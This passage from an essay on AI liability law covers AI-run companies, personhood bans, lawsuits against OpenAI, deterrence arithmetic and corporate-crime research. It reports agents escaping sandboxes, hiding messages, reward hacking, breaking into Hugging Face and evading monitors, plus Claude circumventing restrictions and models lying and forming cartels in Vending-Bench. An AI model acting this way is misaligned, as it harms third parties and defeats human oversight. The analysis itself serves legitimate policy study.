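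|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Ten companies with $1 million each | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| 100 companies with $100,000 each | $100,000 | $1,000 | No |

The owner has put $10 million into the business in every row. All three arrangements would meet a minimum capital requirement of $100,000 per company, but in the last one the victims would receive a hundredth of their losses. With ten companies, the sensors are already a bad investment, which fits Zucca's finding that even entities with a few units each keep most of the protection.

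Shared software makes this worse. If all the vans run on one model and a faulty update makes them all crash on the same morning, the harm could reach $1 billion, with only $10 million to pay for it. Insurance works best when accidents happen independently, but these crashes would share a cause. The developer is best placed to prevent such a fault, but Zucca notes that under current law it bears only a small fraction of the cost.

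He would have courts add together the liability of all entities under common control. In the example, that would bring the owner's expected loss back to $100,000 and make the sensors worth buying again. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. Developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the owners could not pay. By comparison, banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors have to keep only 5 per cent of the risk.

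Zucca also warns against copying the capital rules for insurers, which aim for a 99.5 per cent chance of staying solvent over one year, or enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared fault that would strike once in 1,000 years falls outside the calculation, so the rule gives a company almost no incentive to prevent it.

Before Zucca's paper appeared, Arbel and colleagues had already considered the possibility that AI agents would multiply A-corps. They answered that each A-corp would need registration and capital, and that splitting up a business makes it harder to run. They noted that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

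Businesses do split, however, when it protects them from lawsuits. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. The taxi's owner held shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court ruled that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. A fleet of software agents would be easier to split than a fleet of taxis, because a program can do the paperwork.

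Arbel and colleagues give a better answer elsewhere in their article. They urge courts to be quick to hold owners liable for such manoeuvres and say the law could abolish limited liability for A-corps altogether. Zucca's rule would be more predictable because it does not depend on a judge finding abuse. The rule is compatible with the idea of an A-corp, so a legislature could adopt it. Delaware's draft does not include it, but the committee must approve each AIC and so could limit splitting during the trial.

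### Companies with nobody to jail

Other critics object to AI personhood altogether. In *The Rights Monster*, Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argue that it would be unjustified and disastrous (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). They first reject natural personhood, the kind humans have, arguing that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and would not have the right kind of consciousness anyway. They then turn to machine corporations, which can multiply and which no court can jail. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) predicts that pressure for AI personhood will soon come from companies, individuals and AI systems themselves.

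A court cannot jail an ordinary company, but it can jail the people who run it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that corporate personhood in general works because responsibility always leads back to identifiable humans. If an AI manager commits fraud without its owner's knowledge, there may be no guilty human.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, has warned that legal personality for AI would encourage people to shift risk onto machines to protect themselves. That would reverse the usual rule that people answer for the tools they use. After its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The argument might have had some legal basis if an AI-run company had stood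 between the airline and its passengers.

Left-wing critics connect robot rights to the older fight over corporate power. Pasquale (2024) argues in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, not human rights, and that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) accuses the rich of using corporate personhood to avoid accountability. The history of corporate rights supports only part of this complaint.

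Supporters of AI-run companies can cite Alexander and Simon (2026), who observe in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that governments create companies and can dissolve them, so the fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI system does not apply to an AI-run company. Arbel and colleagues add that a legal way to earn money gives a badly aligned agent less reason to break the rules, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they profited from.

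But dissolving a company does not delete the model that ran it, and that model could be managing another company the next day. Arbel and colleagues compare a model without money or computing power to DNA in a test tube, a fair comparison as long as nobody supplies either. Their hope that other A-corps would defend the legal order also assumes that those companies have different goals, but many of them might run on the same model and share its faults.

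The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Hoel and Aguirre recommend registration, and so do Arbel and colleagues. They mainly disagree over whether a human must control an AI-run company or only own it. Requiring control ensures that someone can be held responsible, but it gives up much of the saving that makes such companies attractive. That tradeoff seems reasonable for businesses that can seriously injure strangers.

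### State bans on AI personhood

Some American states have already legislated against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI.

These laws would stop a judge from declaring that a chatbot has rights. They may not affect an AI-run company, because the legal person is the company and the AI agent is only its manager. Delaware's draft separates the two by having the AIC own the property and appear in court. A lawyer for an AIC doing business in Idaho could accurately say that nobody was asking Idaho to treat an AI system as a person.

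An owner may not need a new kind of company. Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human beings, but American law on limited liability companies is more flexible. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that the founder of such a company could write an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept a company with no human members. In a simpler arrangement that is already in use, a human stays on as owner and lets an agent decide nearly everything. Quinn describes a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna manages the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

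A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further. It would deny AI systems personhood and also bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That is closer to what opponents of AI-run companies want, but a company could still comply by having a human manager approve every decision an agent made. A state could address this by requiring the manager to understand the decisions and answer for them.

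### What each proposal would grant

Personhood is a bundle that legislators can take apart, and these proposals would put very different things in it:

| Power or duty | Law-following AI | A-corp | Delaware's AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property and make contracts | Not needed | Yes, through the company | Yes, through the company |
| Sue and be sued | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Obey the law | Built into the agent, perhaps also a legal duty | The company pays if it breaks the law | The company pays, and officials can have it dissolved |
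| Human involvement | A user or owner, whose illegal orders the agent refuses | A named human owner | One owner, which in the trial is itself an organisation |
| Owner's liability | Existing law | Limited, but open to change | Limited if the company has enough capital, with exceptions |
| Spend money on elections | Not needed | Left open | Not excluded |

Law-following AI is the most modest proposal. It gives an agent duties without any rights, which avoids most of the objections to personhood. However, it offers victims no new source of compensation. The AI-run company gives them a defendant with some money, but its owner may misuse the company's powers. The two proposals could be combined, with a law-following agent managing a company that courts can also fine.

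Legislators should address the last row of the table before they pass any bill. Delaware's draft would give AICs all powers "necessary or convenient" to their purpose, and Montana's voters have just had to narrow the same phrase to keep companies out of elections. Arbel and colleagues argue that humans could stop rich A-corps from taking over because humans will still have the vote and can tax or restrict them. That argument is less reassuring if an AIC can pay for political advertising. Delaware's legislators could exclude this power in a sentence, and the draft reserves their right to change or abolish AICs at any time. Courts might still overturn the exclusion by treating an AIC's spending as its owner's speech.

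## Whether AI harms come from the model or from the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and the State of California largely agree about what the agents did but explain it differently. OpenAI puts much of the blame on how it had trained and tested its models, while California blames the company itself, alleging that it cared more about growth than safety.

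The right remedy depends on whether the harm came from the model or the company, since fines don't give a company technical knowledge it lacks, and better methods don't help if the company won't use them. A company is always responsible in the loose sense that it built the model, so it is more useful to ask what would have prevented the harm and whether the company could already have done it.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

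In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, SHOOTonline reported. Dozens of private suits followed. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

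Since preference training can make a model agreeable by accident, the plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI wanted this result, or knew about it and did too little. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week because competitors were close behind. Another user, Allan Brooks, also alleges a rushed release in a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). No court has yet decided whether either allegation is true.

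OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that states should make rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. In August 2026 it introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all date from before then. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. So OpenAI could have done more for teenagers earlier, and its methods were still unreliable when it tried.

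OpenAI also knew roughly how many vulnerable users it had. It has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) calculates that this is about 630,000 people out of 900 million. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made worse. But individual plaintiffs have an advantage over people who blame social media for their depression, because a chat log records exactly what the system told the plaintiff.

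The states suing OpenAI want it to change ChatGPT and pay penalties and damages. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Until researchers can measure a model's aims, such an order might amount to a ban.

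### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o that praised a self-described prophet. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Soon afterwards, the company said it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

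Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests it relied on measured flattery, although researchers had published ways to measure it by 2023.

The model's flaw came from training, but OpenAI could have caught it with methods it already had. It is harder to say whether a legal duty would have helped. Few regulators in 2025 would have thought to require a test for flattery, though a company worried about lawsuits might have taken its testers' unease more seriously. Users noticed the problem at once and complained publicly, and OpenAI acted without a court order.

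Lines cites OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, so the admission is weaker evidence about the version the company allegedly rushed out a year earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. The agents that attacked it were being tested on how well they could find and exploit security flaws, inside isolated computers called sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, then searched for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into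 some of OpenAI's own systems.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and the company found several causes in how it had trained its models. In an earlier training run, agents had increasingly looked for weaknesses in their surroundings, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI had also trained the main model behind the break-in to be "highly persistent", as CyberScoop reported, and then gave it tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

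Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical. One had doubts but dropped them when another agent told it to go ahead.

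All this supports the technical-first view. OpenAI did not profit from the attack, and the agents misbehaved in a way that OpenAI's training had accidentally encouraged.

Yet OpenAI also had precautions that it did not use. It had left out the safeguards that protect its customers so that it could see what the models were capable of. That goal justifies removing filters that make a model refuse a task, but it doesn't justify leaving the model unmonitored. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though investigators had improved their monitoring using what they learned from the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. In a later experiment, the instructions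 and software that surround the public ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test.

Staff had also seen warnings. In late May one team noticed an agent leaving messages and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff found the agents' messages after an alarm, but decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed a server. The security team rebuilt it without realising what the messages meant, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI accepts that it should have reacted sooner.

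California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published account says that its own alarm went off on 19 July and that staff made the connection the next day.

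*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money people lost, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told CNBC that the suit singles it out for a problem at "every major AI lab".

When every lab has the same problem, it may be because nobody knows how to solve it or because every lab is careless. American courts faced a similar argument over the *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat that lost its barge in a storm because it had no working radio to receive the forecast. Most tugs had no radio at the time, but the judges held the owners liable because a radio was cheap and a whole industry could be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Monitoring agents during a test looks more like a precaution labs could already take than an unsolved scientific problem.

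### Claude on real websites

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, but complained that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report it.

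Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could have done earlier without any progress in alignment. The report also makes it harder to blame OpenAI's culture alone, because a rival with its own training methods and staff had a similar problem.

| Case | Likely cause | What the company knew | Would better training have prevented it? | Would a legal duty have prevented it? |
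|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and users in distress (alleged) | Agreeable answers and, allegedly, a rushed release | Disputed, though OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of illness | Partly | Partly, for instance a duty to protect minors |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Training on users' ratings, with no test for flattery | Some testers had doubts | Yes | Perhaps, if it had given those doubts more weight |
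| Break-in at Hugging Face | Rewards for shortcuts, and tests without monitoring | Staff had seen warning signs since May | Perhaps, but not reliably | Probably, if it had required monitoring |
| Claude on real websites | A habit of working around restrictions, and tests with live internet access | Little, in at least one case, until two months later | Perhaps, but not reliably | Probably, if it had required isolation |

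### Models trained to win customers and votes

Real incidents combine a company's goals, training methods and carelessness, while an experiment can change one of these at a time. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when training rewards a model for commercial or political success. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model, simulating an audience, chose the versions it preferred, and further training made the two models write more like the chosen versions.

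| Setting | Gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. The percentages in the right-hand column are relative, so even the largest could reflect a small absolute increase. If one post in 100 had contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6 per cent would mean just under three in 100 afterwards. Simulated customers may also be easier to fool than real ones, so the experiment can't predict how much a real seller would gain by lying.

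Harm can come from an ordinary business goal without any order to deceive. If a seller trains an AI model to increase sales, the training rewards whatever increases them, including false claims. The seller could add a penalty for false claims, but somebody would have to check the claims, and a competitor that didn't bother might sell more. Laws against false advertising deal with this by binding all sellers.

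### Agents told to make money

Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up behind the AI-run shop Andon Market, gives agents a profit goal directly. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints, and is scored on the money it has at the end. BusinessDay reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. It finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6's figure was an average over five runs, and the model formed a price-fixing cartel in a version where several agents compete at one location.

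In the simulation, earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 did neither and fixed prices less often. It also earned less, but honesty may not be the reason, because at its highest effort setting it had to condense its memory much more often.

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 then made a record average of about $11,182 running the vending business alone. TechFeed reported that in a contest against other models that July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows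 Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and broke agreements with rival agents.

Days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models. Both results could be right, because a general audit covers many ordinary situations, while Vending-Bench puts a model under constant pressure to make money.

Misconduct doesn't seem necessary for success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with honest tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The report relies on Altman, who runs OpenAI, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

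These tests are better evidence about models than about the profit motive. Different models are given the same goal and behave very differently, so training must matter. To find out how much the goal matters, Andon Labs would have to run the same model again with orders to make money honestly. A model may also treat a lie in a simulation as a move in a game. Andon Labs also watches for fraud at real vending machines, but its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers only seven, with total sales of just over $14,000.

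### California's AB 316

Suppose a real shop's agent fixed prices with its competitors. The owner might say that the agent thought of it by itself, and may well be right. California ruled out that excuse in civil cases with AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

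Leo Strine's proposal for strict liability would make companies pay for everything their AI does. Under AB 316, the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case must still prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The company can answer that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly or wholly to blame. AB 316 still allows the argument OpenAI made in November 2025, as part of its response to the family of the 16-year-old, that he had misused ChatGPT.

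Foreseeability is also central to California's suit over Hugging Face, although the state relies mainly on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. OpenAI can argue that it had tested its sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, but California can point to the warnings in May and June. The state probably has the better argument, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened.

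Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, thinks existing law can handle most such cases. He argues that every machine-learning system starts with a goal that some human chose, and that other people then choose the training data, the safeguards and the users. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose manufacturer chooses how to make it but not which side comes up. Courts can therefore ask who made each choice, whether it caused the harm, and how to divide the blame.

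One of Hilbert's examples is an American health-care algorithm that decided which patients should get extra help. Its designers used past medical spending to estimate how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients, so they had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. This harm clearly resulted from a human decision. Hilbert traces every other harm to one too, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which he traces to OpenAI's decision to reward agents for solving a test. His argument is useful for identifying defendants, but less useful for judging whether they could have built a safer system.

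Many plaintiffs, like Strine's pedestrian, will be unable to show what the company did wrong. Hilbert suggests that when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume that it was defective unless the company can show that it took adequate care. This presumption would go well beyond AB 316 and give companies a reason to keep good records of their testing. The resulting damages may or may not deter them.

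### Which harms fit which account

The law-first account fits best when an AI system does exactly what its customers want. Several American landlords allegedly used shared pricing software to coordinate rents, as a cartel would. If they did, the software harmed tenants by doing what the landlords wanted, and making it more obedient would not have helped. Only a rule against the practice, or an agent trained to put the law above its owner's wishes, would have protected the tenants.

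ChatGPT's alleged harms and the flattering update fit both accounts. Engineers didn't fully understand what their training would produce, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to release a product that people enjoyed using. El and Zou's experiment also fits both, since a commercial goal led to deception only because the training rewarded it.

The break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's actions on real websites come closest to fitting the technical-first account, because the agents did things their makers did not want. Isolation or monitoring would probably still have prevented most of the harm. A failure is purely technical if a careful company could not have prevented it with any method available at the time, short of not building the system. None of these cases clearly qualifies, which favours the law-first view of the harms AI has done so far.

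That may not remain true. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before July, and the agents still escaped. As agents get better at finding flaws their makers missed, a company could take every precaution a court would expect and still lose control of them.

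## How far legal remedies have restrained companies

Most plaintiffs who sue AI companies seek financial compensation. People who put law first also hope that these lawsuits will deter companies, which would prevent a harm if they expected to lose more from it than they would gain. Criminologists and economists have studied for decades whether penalties deter ordinary companies. Their results are patchy, but on the whole they suggest that inspection works better than punishment alone.

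### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a company that cares only about money can earn $200 million from a product that will do $400 million of harm to other people. The victims may never learn what injured them or be able to prove it, so there is only a 25 per cent chance that a court will hold the company liable.

The company compares its gain with its expected cost, which is the chance of liability multiplied by the amount it would pay. If courts award damages equal to the harm, the expected cost is 0.25 × $400 million, or $100 million. The company sells the product because it comes out $100 million ahead on average.

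Courts could make up for the low chance of liability by dividing the harm by that chance, which gives an award of $400 million ÷ 0.25, or $1.6 billion. The company's expected cost is then $400 million, the same as the harm, and it drops the product. But no company can pay more than it has. If this one has only $600 million, including the profit from the product, it is judgment-proof against the rest of the award. Its expected cost is then at most 0.25 × $600 million, or $150 million, so it sells the product.

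In general, such a company goes ahead whenever:

gain > chance of liability × (the award or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Once an award exceeds a company's assets, increasing it further doesn't add to deterrence, but increasing the chance of liability does. If inspections raise that chance to 60 per cent, ordinary damages have an expected cost of $240 million, and even the poorer company gives up the product.

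| Company's assets | Chance of liability | Award | Expected cost | Does it sell the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several billion dollars | 25% | $400 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Several billion dollars | 25% | $1.6 billion | $400 million | No |
| $600 million | 25% | $1.6 billion, of which it can pay $600 million | $150 million | Yes |
| $600 million | 60% | $400 million | $240 million | No |

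In practice, the executives who approve a product may have collected their bonuses and left by the time a court rules, so shareholders pay for a decision they didn't make. A company can also lose customers over a scandal, which adds to the legal penalty.

Companies can also choose to be judgment-proof, meaning that they hold too few assets to pay damages. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied American industries that exposed workers to slow-acting hazards such as carcinogens. They estimated in 1990 that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small companies in the whole economy by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Thinly funded companies run by AI would make it cheaper to escape liability in this way.

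Nobody knows the chance that an offending company will face a penalty, because undetected offences leave no record. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated it for fraud at large American companies by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. These clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. By comparing the frauds that then came to light with those at other companies, the three economists concluded that normally only about a third are detected. At that rate, a penalty must be about three times the gain to make fraud unprofitable.

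### Damages for near misses

Leo Strine wants strict liability for harm that AI causes. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to identify a precaution that the company should have taken, which makes the company more likely to be held liable but doesn't increase the award. When engineers themselves don't know how to make a system reliable, the plaintiff may have no such precaution to identify. The obvious precaution is not to build the system, but that doesn't count under current American law, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil on the online forum LessWrong.

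In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also proposes charging companies in advance for disasters that would be too large for any company to pay for. For example, if an AI system did modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not occur.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and hides this both from its human supervisors and from another AI system that is monitoring it. A hundred volunteers fall ill and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But the court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average:

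0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each volunteer would therefore receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. The $2.01 billion total would hurt a large AI developer, but it might be able to pay, whereas no developer could pay $1 trillion.

The weak point is the estimate of 0.2 per cent. A jury that put the chance at 0.02 per cent would award a tenth as much, and nobody yet has a good way to choose between those figures. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem but replies that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, if only implicitly. A regulator must make that estimate in advance, while a jury has a real failure to learn from. That is a fair point, but the regulator's task is easier in one respect, because it can reasonably require a company to monitor its agents during tests without deciding whether the risk is one in 500 or one in 5,000.

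The example also assumes that a dangerous system will produce a lawsuit before it produces a catastrophe. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems did so, the company's expected cost would fall to about $200 million. Restoring it to $2 billion would take an award of $20 billion, which many companies could not pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, are rare. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that warning shots occur for at least some kinds of failure.

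One reader on LessWrong hoped for a policy that would not discourage early warning shots. Weil acknowledged that companies might eliminate small, embarrassing failures without doing much about the large risk. He would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the larger danger. In the drug trial, better medical screening might have protected the volunteers while leaving the system as deceptive as before. A company that neglected screening should pay ordinary damages for that, and should pay for the trillion-dollar risk only if it also neglected to make the system honest.

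American courts could not easily adopt Weil's scheme. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would seldom satisfy the Constitution, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. He mainly wants legislatures to make the change, but a statute can't simply remove a constitutional limit.

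Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance looks more practical. A developer would have to carry liability insurance that increased with its models' dangerous abilities. If it couldn't find an affordable policy, it could release the model only if investors put up enough money to replace the insurance. Something similar has worked before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, because every explosion cost it money. Weil concedes that compulsory insurance is partly a form of regulation. He was still recommending it, along with strict liability and the new punitive damages, in a talk at Harvard (2026).

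He has good reason to prefer liability to detailed rules. A regulator is poorly placed to make companies discover new precautions, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to fund research into those precautions. But all of this assumes that companies respond to expected penalties roughly as the calculations predict.

### What the studies of corporate crime found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) made the first systematic attempt to find out how far legal remedies restrain companies. Their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, covered 106 studies and was written for the Campbell Collaboration, which assesses research on social policy. They defined corporate crime broadly, as anything punishable by law that a company does or that employees do on its behalf, from price-fixing to illegal pollution. They sorted the studies by remedy, by whether the researchers had measured individuals,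 companies or whole regions, and by whether the data covered one moment or several years.

This produced 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. The main results for companies are below, all from studies that looked at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

| Remedy | Number of effects averaged | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
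|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | 0.02 (difference between groups) | Narrowly not |
| Punishments, such as fines | 10 | 0.08 (correlation) | No |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 18 | −0.06 (correlation) | No |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 8 | 0.87 (difference between groups) | Yes |
| Several remedies together | 6 | 0.11 (correlation) | Yes |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and one of 0.11 is small because it means differences in the remedy account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in offending. A difference between groups is measured in standard deviations, and 0.87 is large. If offending followed a bell curve, the typical company under the regulation would offend less than about four in five of the comparison companies.

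One set of studies found that regulation greatly reduced offending, while another, larger set found that it had no effect or slightly increased it. Simpson and colleagues wondered whether heavy regulation provokes some companies into defiance, but they called this conjecture. Another explanation is that inspectors tend to visit companies that already break the rules, and find more violations the more often they visit. Both effects would make inspection look useless or harmful in the records even if it worked.

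The review's summary describes none of the company-level effects of regulation as significant, although the detailed results include the strong one in the table. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, then used the review to label corporate crime deterrence "Ineffective". That rating relies on the 18 unfavourable effects of regulation and leaves out the eight favourable ones and the results for mixed remedies, so "Unproven" would have been fairer.

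Two years later, much the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Among remedies used alone, only regulation significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Mixtures of remedies had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The team recommended regular inspections combined with advice to the industry, with a variety of penalties in reserve. This resembles the "enforcement pyramid" of the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company won't cooperate, moves up through warnings and fines to taking away its licence.

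The finding about mixtures of remedies is weaker than it sounds, because some of the studies behind it asked people how likely they thought prosecution and inspection were and added the answers together, rather than observing a regulator that used several remedies. Simpson and colleagues also found that studies based on self-reports usually showed more deterrence than studies based on official records, and that weaker research designs tended to produce more encouraging results.

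A more basic problem with averaging such studies is that they cover offences with little in common except that a company is to blame, such as price-fixing cartels, chemical spills and missing safety signs. A remedy that stops one may do nothing about another. Members of the team later made this criticism of their own method in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), calling it problematic to apply meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies, to a subject with such loose boundaries.

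Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020), Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson planned to add studies published after 2011 and hoped to report by August 2021, but a database of policy research still lists their update as "Ongoing". *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, relies heavily on the older analysis. It concludes that passing new laws achieves nothing by itself, and that fines seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high. The need for very high fines at least fits the arithmetic, since an ordinary fine is too small when the chance of detection is low.

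The most recent review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), is about offenders rather than remedies. It examined 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies broke the law occasionally, some did so repeatedly, and others had no recorded offences. Large companies were more likely to offend in most of the studies that compared sizes. These differences between companies roughly support Robert Hare's objection to the diagnosis in *The Corporation*, and suggest that regulators should spend more of their time on the repeat offenders.

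### Inspections chosen at random

California's safety regulator picked some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random. This let researchers test whether inspections work without the comparison being skewed by inspectors choosing the worst workplaces. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions that inspectors had not visited.

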